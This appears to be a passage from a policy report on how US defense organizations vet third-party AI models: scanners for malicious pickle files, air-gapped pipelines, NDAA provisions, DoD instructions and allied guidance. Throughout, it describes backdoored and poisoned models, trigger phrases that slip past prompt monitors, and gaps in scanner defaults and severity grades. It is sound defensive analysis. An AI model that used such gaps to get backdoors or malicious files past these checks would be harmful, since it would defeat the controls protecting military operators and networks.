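The Army considered requiring contractors to supply AI bills of materials. Its Project Linchpin is building a controlled environment in which the Army can test, retrain and deliver AI models for intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. Breaking Defense reported that the project's office asked companies in October 2023 for ideas on an AI bill of materials.

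Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) lists the three parts of the Army's proposal:

- a list of the software used to build and test the model
- a description of the model's design, training data, training settings and intended use
- a history of the data used to create it

Companies objected that this would expose their intellectual property. By spring 2024, the Army had dropped the plan in favor of a shorter "summary card", according to Breaking Defense. Young Bang, then a senior Army acquisition official, compared it to a baseball card with "certain stats about the algorithm". It is unclear from his description whether the card would name the base model or the training data. Without the base model's name, the Army could not use the cards to find other systems built on a model that was later found to have a backdoor.

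The Army continued to pay for other ways to vet models. Linchpin gave Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat two contracts, worth up to $2 million in total, to develop tools for checking AI, including its traceability. *Army leverages Army SBIR and xTech prize competitions to secure AI pipeline* (Volkwine, 2024) describes #DefendAI, a new framework for managing the risks of outside companies' algorithms. It also reports $30 million in small-business funding that year for "Automated Detection and Prevention". This category covers automated controls that stop threats in general, so the figure doesn't measure spending on model scanners.

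Bang repeatedly warned about poisoned data and trojans. Asked whether the Army had found any in Linchpin, he told DefenseScoop (2024) that "we know they're out there", on both the commercial and the Defense Department side. He did not tie the warning to a particular model.

### Purchases without published results

None of these announcements and program records gives the number of models scanned, malicious files found or false alarms raised, and none includes an independent evaluation of a scanner on a defense network. The Air Force may have measured all of this under the 2023 contract and withheld the results, since publishing a scanner's misses would help attackers. Without those results, an outside buyer can't treat the contract as evidence of accuracy.

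HiddenLayer's sales page for government buyers, *Securing AI for National Resilience*, has the heading "Trusted by Government and Defense Leaders" but gives no detection rates. It includes praise for the product from people it identifies by their past or present jobs at companies and, in one case, the National Football League.

The TrojAI program's final report is a published US government evaluation, but it covers research tools for finding behavioral backdoors, not commercial file scanners. All the buyers named here are American, so these records don't show what allied forces have bought.

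### Running a scanner without an internet connection

Many sensitive defense systems run on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Suppliers have published instructions for using scanners on these networks. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Release Notes* (2025) announce version 2025.11.03, the first release of its whole platform for air-gapped networks. Customers had been able to run versions of HiddenLayer's scanner on their own computers since at least July 2024.

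According to HiddenLayer's *Airgap Installation*, staff first use a connected machine to download the scanner as a container image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. They carry the image to the isolated network and put it in a private registry, an internal store from which other machines can fetch it. They then run the scanner on a folder of models.

HiddenLayer's sample scan of a harmless pickle file took about a quarter of a second. The result lists the functions and classes the pickle refers to, gives the file's SHA-256 hash, and rates the file "safe". The scanner needs at least eight processor cores and 168 gigabytes of memory, according to HiddenLayer's *Prerequisites*. It can run on its own, but displaying the results in HiddenLayer's console requires at least two more machines, a database and several other services.

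According to the release notes, the offline platform's features lag behind the hosted version's, and some need an internet connection. HiddenLayer's *Airgap Getting Started* nevertheless claims "the same functionality" for the offline scanner, but that scanner can't download a repository directly from Hugging Face, as the connected one can.

### The route of one open model

The table shows a sensible way a defense team could bring a public vehicle classifier into an air-gapped network if its maker offers it only as a PyTorch pickle. "Documented" means that a supplier has published instructions for the step, not that a defense organization is known to follow them. Cloudera, a data-management software company, tells customers how to download models from a hub and transfer them by hand to a disconnected registry. The inferred steps follow from the weaknesses of pickles, scanners and signatures.

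| Step | What staff do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetch a fixed version of the model on a connected machine | Download documented by Cloudera, fixed version inferred |
| Quarantine | Store the files where nobody can load them by accident | Inferred |
| Scan | Check the whole folder and stop on any detection or error | Documented by HiddenLayer |
| Convert | Open the pickle on an isolated machine and save the weights as safetensors | Inferred |
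| Hash and sign | Record the hashes of the original and the converted file, then sign the converted one | Hashing documented by HiddenLayer, signing inferred |
| Approve | Enter the signed file and its scan report in a registry of approved models | Inferred |
| Transfer | Carry the approved file to the isolated network | Documented by Cloudera |
| Repeat scan | Check the signature and hash, scan again, and add the file to the internal registry | Registry documented by Cloudera, checks and repeat scan inferred |

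Linchpin is the closest defense example in these records. Bang described an environment owned by the Army or the Defense Department where staff could bring in outside algorithms and retrain or validate them. He did not specify the steps.

According to HiddenLayer's *Command-Line Arguments*, the scanner by default returns exit code 0 even when it detects something malicious, so a gateway that relies on the code would admit the file. Staff have to add the option `--detections-are-errors` to make it return 1 or more for a detection. HiddenLayer's list of exit codes does not mention files in a format the scanner can't read, so the gateway should also check the report's separate counts of failed and unknown files.

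The classifier may come with a Python script that builds its structure. In February 2025, HiddenLayer changed its scanner to recognize Python and shell scripts without scanning them, according to its *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025). This reduced "unsupported file" errors, but a clean report on the folder may not cover the script, so someone has to check it separately.

Staff should keep the original pickle in quarantine after the conversion so that they can rescan it when new detection rules are released. Scanning the safetensors copy will not reveal an attack in the original. If the pickle was malicious, the isolated machine that opened it would have run the attacker's code and might have written altered weights to the copy.

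The repeat scan adds little if it uses the same scanner version as the first. The hash already shows whether the file changed in transit, and the same rules applied to the same bytes should give the same result. A second scan is more useful if it uses a different company's scanner or runs later, when the rules have changed.

### Updating the rules offline

HiddenLayer changed its detections in most months between June 2024 and September 2025 and delivered the changes in new versions of the scanner. Its offline instructions describe no separate download for rules, so an isolated site probably has to bring in a new container image each time, by the same route as the first. This sequence of download, transfer and loading is common. GitLab (2025) describes it for its own security scanners, and Cisco uses it to upgrade an AI security tool called DefenseClaw.

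A site that stayed on HiddenLayer's late November 2024 version would have missed the rule added that December for a NumPy function that can run system commands, and the rule added in April 2025 for a flaw that lets a Keras file run code even in safe mode. If staff bring in updates every 90 days, they wait an average of 45 days for a new rule, plus the time needed to approve the update.

A scanner update can also change what the gateway blocks. In March 2025, HiddenLayer raised its grade for suspicious functions from medium to high and lowered that for embedded payloads from medium to low. A gateway set to block everything graded medium or above would have started admitting files with embedded payloads. Staff can catch these changes by testing each new version on a fixed set of harmless and malicious files before switching to it. They should also record the scanner version with every result.

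The scanner image is third-party software that will have access to every incoming model. HiddenLayer's offline instructions include no step for checking a signature on it. They also identify the image by the label "airgapped" instead of a version number, so two sites that download it on different days may get different scanners. Recording the image's hash at each site would show whether they did.

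Tools that use a language model need one more change on isolated networks. DefenseClaw normally sends some decisions to an outside model, so Cisco tells users on these networks to turn this off or supply their own model.

### When the vendor supplies a service

Many vendors don't deliver a model file. Instead, the customer sends prompts to a model on the vendor's computers and receives its answers. A pickle in the vendor's copy can't run code on the customer's machine, because the customer never opens it. But the customer also has no file to scan, hash or convert, and can test only the model's answers. The vendor can replace the model without changing the service's name, so an earlier test is weak evidence about the model now in use.

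The customer can instead monitor traffic with HiddenLayer's AIDR, which can sit between users and a hosted model and inspect each prompt and reply. With the sample settings in its installation guide, a suspected prompt injection (text meant to override the model's instructions) raises an alert but still goes through unless the customer changes the setting. The categories in the settings include personal information, program code and web addresses, but not behavioral backdoors, so a trigger phrase that looked like ordinary text would probably go undetected.

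An air-gapped network can't reach a service on the public internet, so the vendor has to install its system inside the network. Since the customer will have physical access to the files, it can negotiate the right to scan them before installation. If the vendor refuses, the customer can ask for its scan reports, a component list, notice of every model change and a signed hash of each version. An auditor with access to the system could later use the hash to check which version was running, though the hash would not let the customer inspect the model.

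## What US law and allied guidance require

The main US rules on AI security do not directly require anyone to scan model files, so a defense customer may have to negotiate for a vendor's scan reports. Congress has told the Defense Department to write a policy on attacks through model files and to set security requirements for contractors. The department's own rules already call for evidence of where software came from. The most specific advice on file formats and scanners is in voluntary guidance from cyber agencies in eight countries.

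### The policy Congress ordered in section 1512

Each year Congress sets defense policy in a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Its clearest reference to malicious model files is in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI systems and models. The policy must address threats that include "model serialization attacks" and "model tampering", as well as data leakage, supply chain attacks, and several ways of manipulating or copying a model by sending it inputs.

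Congress did not define these terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, uses "model serialization attack" for malicious code that someone adds to a model package while saving it. A pickle that calls `exec` fits this description. Altered weights or an added branch in the computation graph would presumably count as tampering. A behavioral backdoor that the maker trained in from the start fits neither term well, because nobody altered a finished model. The policy could still treat it as a supply chain attack.

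The secretary has a lot of freedom in how to "address" these threats. The policy could ban pickles, require a scan of every file, or tell each service to manage the risk as it sees fit. The policy also has to cover security measures throughout a system's life, standards for testing and auditing, and staff training.

Congress also ordered a review of the department's AI security practices, with a report due to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in existing protection, assess the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, and analyze whether commercial security products could help. It could therefore give lawmakers some of the results missing from the public record of scanner purchases, although Congress did not specifically ask for detection rates.

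It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. The law does not require it to publish the policy or the report, so either could exist without being public. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a new software instruction that the department's chief information officer approved on August 31, 2026, is one indirect sign that the policy was late. It still relies on the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) for AI cybersecurity requirements, and its reference list includes no policy under section 1512.

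Anyone checking compliance should use the text of the law rather than a summary. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning among the risks that section 1512 covers, but that wording comes from section 1513. The summary also omits serialization attacks.

### Requirements for contractors in section 1513

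Section 1512 binds the department, while U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) should eventually bind its contractors. The secretary must develop a framework of security standards for the AI that the department acquires. The framework covers a model's source code, training data and weights. The secretary must then amend the defense procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to apply the framework to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI under an agreement with the department.

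Contractors have no new duty under this section until the department acts. Congress required a progress update by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for finishing the framework.

The security requirements must be proportional to the risk that someone steals or tampers with the technology. The most capable AI systems take priority, and the strictest rules should offer protection similar to that required for national security systems. A small vehicle classifier would probably fall under lighter rules, even if its answers mattered a great deal to the soldiers using it.

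Congress listed data poisoning and adversarial tampering among the risks but did not mention serialization attacks. A contractor could secure its own servers well and still deliver a downloaded base model that contains malicious code. To prevent this, the department would have to include a check of incoming files in the framework.

The secretary also has to weigh the benefit of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development. A format check or an automated scan should be easy to justify because it takes seconds. Requiring full training records would be harder to justify for a low-risk system, and some contractors would resist it, as they did when the Army proposed an AI bill of materials.

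Ferraro (2026), in *CMMC For AI?*, expects the framework to influence security standards well beyond defense. He writes that the department must build it into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, an existing program for contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data. The statute is slightly weaker, requiring this only "to the maximum extent feasible".

### Assessing the models in use

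*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a team from across the Defense Department, led by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to create a standard framework for assessing AI models. The secretary had to set up the team by June 1, 2026, and the team must finish the framework by June 1, 2027. The department must then assess every "major" AI system by January 1, 2028.

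A system counts as major only if it passes three tests:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm.
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or other functions of the department.

The compulsory assessment would therefore not cover a vehicle classifier with 300 users, no matter what depended on its output. The framework must include testing procedures and requirements for documentation and security. Congress left the team to decide the details, such as whether to include a file scan.

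The act also covers intelligence agencies. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other states. Section 6603 concerns publicly available models in classified environments and orders policies on testing standards. These policies could affect how an open model enters an air-gapped network, but the standards in the summary concern performance, safety and trustworthiness rather than malicious files.

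### Banned developers and distrusted vendors

Some rules depend on who made a model. Section 1532 of the same act bars the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, or developers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for research, training, evaluation and some national security work, such as counterterrorism. A safetensors copy of DeepSeek-R1 could pass every scan for malicious code and still fall under this ban.

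A US vendor may have retrained a Chinese model and renamed it. The Congressional Research Service does not say whether the ban covers such models, so a buyer would need to check the statute's definitions. Either way, the buyer first has to identify the base model. A component list may name the base model, and an ancestry test may provide evidence if the vendor has left it out.

In law, "supply-chain risk" can also mean that the government distrusts a vendor, a problem that file scanning doesn't address. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that the Trump administration gave Anthropic this label after the company refused to allow unrestricted use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In late October 2026, Anthropic was asking the full D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to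 rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

### Proposals for fiscal 2027

In June 2026, the House Armed Services Committee approved two relevant proposals for the following year's act. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes one as a framework for authorizing the security of AI models and deploying them faster on the department's shared platforms. The other would create a department-wide program for reporting and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If staff reported malicious model files through the program, the department could start counting how many reach its networks, though it might not publish the number.

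The Senate Armed Services Committee wanted all the services to follow the same process for managing cyber risk, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. A shared process might help one service reuse another's scan report.

The House passed its bill, including the incident program, on July 22. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. In mid-November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a spending bill, still cited the act by its Senate bill number, which suggests that the act had not become law.

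A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). A contract should not list any of these proposals as an existing duty.

### What Instruction 8430.01 requires

Department of War Instruction 8430.01 took effect on September 8, 2026. It binds the services, combatant commands and defense agencies, which must request an exception to depart from it. It does not cover software the department funds from its research and prototype budgets, unless that software moves into acquisition or operational use.

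Section 3.5 requires machine-readable evidence for all software on defense networks, showing what components it contains, that nobody tampered with it while it was being built, and that it is secure. Officials use this evidence when they decide on a system's risk. The exact standards are to appear on the department's Cybersecurity Knowledge Service. Much of that site is open only to people with a defense identity card, so outsiders may be unable to check whether the standards mention model files.

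Before choosing third-party software, staff also have to consider, among other risks, how trustworthy the source is, whether a foreign adversary could control the project, and whether strong integrity checks, such as cryptographic signatures, are available. For open-source software, they have to look at who runs the project and how its members review changes. These questions are also worth asking about a model from a public hub, which may come from a single unknown account.

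It is less clear that the instruction applies to model files. It defines software as programs made up of instructions or rules that cause a computer to perform an operation, plus the source code and design information needed to produce them, and does not mention weights. A pickle file arguably counts because it is a series of instructions, but one could argue that a safetensors file does not, since it contains only numbers and descriptive text. The safer reading is to treat a model as a component of the software that runs it, but the department should settle this in writing.

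Section 3.6, on AI in software development, requires software teams to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This requirement covers a coding assistant that wrote part of a program or a model that tested it, but not a vehicle classifier that is only a component of the finished product. It is narrower than the section heading, "AI Component Transparency", and a later reference to "AI-driven components" might suggest.

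The same section has a rule on "each AI-enabled capability", which does cover a classifier inside a product. Teams must identify each capability's risks, set performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them. The rule does not require the model's name, hash or origin, so a buyer who wants those for every model in a product should request them in the contract.

The instruction also allows staff to use AI tools to develop the department's own software only if the tools' makers followed the AI cybersecurity requirements in the department's 2025 guide. The guide is otherwise advice and lets organizations choose among its recommendations, so it is hard to say exactly what a toolmaker must do to comply.

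### Advice from eight countries

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published the joint guidance in October 2025 and updated it on March 5, 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States also took part, including the US National Security Agency. Under the guidance, each organization decides which measures to adopt.

On file formats, the agencies recommend storing weights in a form that cannot run code, using graph formats that users cannot alter, and loading files with safe options such as PyTorch's weights-only setting. They write that these methods "rarely have significant downsides". That is true of safetensors for an ordinary weights file, but too optimistic for a team that uses YOLO models, many of which PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. A fixed graph format also does not help if an attacker added a branch to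 the graph before the publisher saved the file.

The guidance recommends using hashes and digital signatures to check integrity, but correctly warns that these do not reveal changes made before publication. It also advises organizations to keep a registry of the exact model versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and to put each new version through the same checks. Organizations are told to require an AI bill of materials or an equivalent document from suppliers.

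The agencies want models tested for performance before they enter use and at intervals afterward, because unexpected results can be a sign of poisoning. This is sound advice for models that keep learning or were recently retrained. It does little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, because such backdoors, by the agencies' own description, behave normally until someone activates them.

They suggest that organizations consider model scanners, which look for malicious content or data hidden in weights. But they warn that the effectiveness of AI security tools "can be hard to verify", and tell users to assess a tool themselves before relying on it. They also cite research showing that malicious files still get past the checks on public sharing sites.

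The agencies suggest that pruning, compression or light retraining can disrupt malware hidden in a model, but MaleficNet's payloads survived retraining and one form of pruning. Staff should not assume that any of these treatments has cleaned a model unless tests show that it also disrupts malware hidden by more robust methods such as MaleficNet.

### One scan report on its way through authorization

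Suppose a team wants to add the vehicle classifier to an image analysis system that already has permission to operate. It has a scan report that rates the original pickle "safe", lists the functions it calls and gives its hash. The 2025 Department of Defense guide describes how this report reaches the authorizing official:

1. The team assesses the model under a process called "Assess Only". A model does not receive its own permission to operate, but its host system does. The team chooses which security controls apply, meaning safeguards from a standard government list, and gathers evidence that the model meets them.
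2. It puts the scan results together with the model's source, its training background, the results of cybersecurity tests and a software bill of materials.
3. It adds this evidence to the authorization package of the host system, which may be a server, a cloud service, a weapon or a small device in the field.
4. A security control assessor reviews the package before it goes to the authorizing official.
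5. The official decides whether the new model changes the system's risk enough to need a new authorization. For a model that joins an approved system, the department expects that it typically will not.

The department lists relevant controls in an appendix but does not explain what a model scan proves for each one. The table gives a reasonable interpretation of what it proves.

| Security control | What the scan report contributes | What the team still needs |
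|---|---|---|
| Malicious code protection (SI-3) | The scanner found nothing that it treats as dangerous | The scanner's version and miss rate, and a check of any scripts it skipped |
| Preventing code from running automatically (SC-18(4)) | A list of the functions the pickle would call | A conversion to safetensors or a restricted loader, to stop those calls |
| Integrity checks (SI-7(1)) | The hash of the file that the scanner read | An earlier hash or the maker's signature to compare it with |
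| Provenance (SR-4) | Nothing beyond the hash | Records of who made the model, from what, and who changed it |
| Proof that the model is genuine and unaltered (SR-4(3)) | Nothing on its own | The maker's signature, checked with a key from a separate source |
| Developer testing and evaluation (SA-11) | Nothing about the model's answers | Test results for the intended use |

If the team converts the pickle to safetensors, it also needs a record linking the hash in the report to the hash of the safetensors file. Otherwise, the report covers only the pickle, which the system never loads.

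The appendix lists these controls in three separate tables: provenance under design and acquisition, integrity checks under development, and malicious code protection under deployment. A team that downloads a finished model and reads only the deployment table would miss provenance and integrity checks, so it should use all three. The department describes the tables as a starting point, and the guide does not discuss pickle, safetensors or other model file formats.

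According to the guide, administrators should keep fixing the host system or application if a scan of it produces high or critical findings. A team that applied the same threshold to model scans could overlook embedded payloads, which HiddenLayer grades as low. A local rule that sends every embedded payload to an analyst would solve this.

The appendix also acknowledges that an attacker can poison a model with a hidden flaw that a trigger later activates, and that this may be difficult to detect. It recommends securing the training environment and monitoring the training. These measures are useful when the department trains the model itself, but they cannot help a team that received its classifier already trained, and no entry in the scan report makes up for their absence.

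The department says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much evidence is enough, so the authorizing official has to judge whether the scan was good enough for the threat, whether missing records of the model's origin matter, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A classifier that sorts old photographs for an archive needs less evidence than one that helps choose targets. The official is not responsible for the model's accuracy but should take it into account.

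If the team cannot fix a problem, the official can refuse authorization or accept the remaining risk in a formal plan for dealing with it. If the evidence is incomplete, the official can also grant a limited authorization with conditions. For the classifier, the conditions might be running it without network access, having analysts confirm its answers, and getting the missing records within 90 days.

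Instruction 8430.01 directs other officials to accept standard evidence from the department's software platforms instead of repeating the assessment. This saves time, but a malicious file that one scanner missed could spread to many systems under the same report. The report should state the scanner version and the date so that each new user can decide whether to scan again.

### Speed and time for vetting

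In January 2026, the Secretary of Defense issued an AI strategy that put speed first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, describes the strategy's "wartime footing", its new timelines for AI development and its aim of making the military an "AI first" force. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said monthly AI users had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in six months, according to Military Times.

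Other federal measures also aim to speed up adoption, but they call for security too. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act sets mandatory timelines for authorizing officials who review cloud services. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to remove barriers to AI and to test it for security and reliability. The memorandum also calls for contracts to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially modify a system.

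Supporters of faster reviews have a serious case. US rivals are investing heavily in military AI, and a model that spends a year in review may be out of date when troops receive it. Staff who cannot get an approved tool may turn to an unapproved one that nobody has scanned. Long reviews can also produce little information. At one prompt a second, the three million prompts needed to look for a one-in-a-million trigger would take 35 days, and the test could still miss a rarer trigger.

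The case for vetting is strongest where a mistake is hard to undo. A malicious pickle file runs its code as soon as someone loads it, so checking it afterward is too late. A model added to an approved system may gain access to that system's data without a new authorization. Officials will find it harder to withdraw a model that thousands of people already depend on. The department may also lack the staff for this work, since GAO found workforce problems in the office that leads the department's responsible AI program.

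Officials can avoid much of the conflict by separating quick checks from slow ones. Staff can check a file's format, hash and signature and run a scan in seconds or minutes, so a deadline is no reason to skip these steps. Investigating alarms, tracing a model's origin and testing its behavior take longer, but some of this work can happen before release. Michael described a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government 30 days to examine models that could serve as cyber weapons. He said the government could use the time to find vulnerabilities in systems across the country, such as electricity grids and public hospitals. A vendor could also hand over signed hashes and training records in that time.

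The time allowed for slow checks should depend on how the model will be used. An official could grant a new model conditional authorization for unclassified office work while testers continue to examine it, but withhold approval for its use in a weapon system until the testers finish and the vendor has documented the base model.
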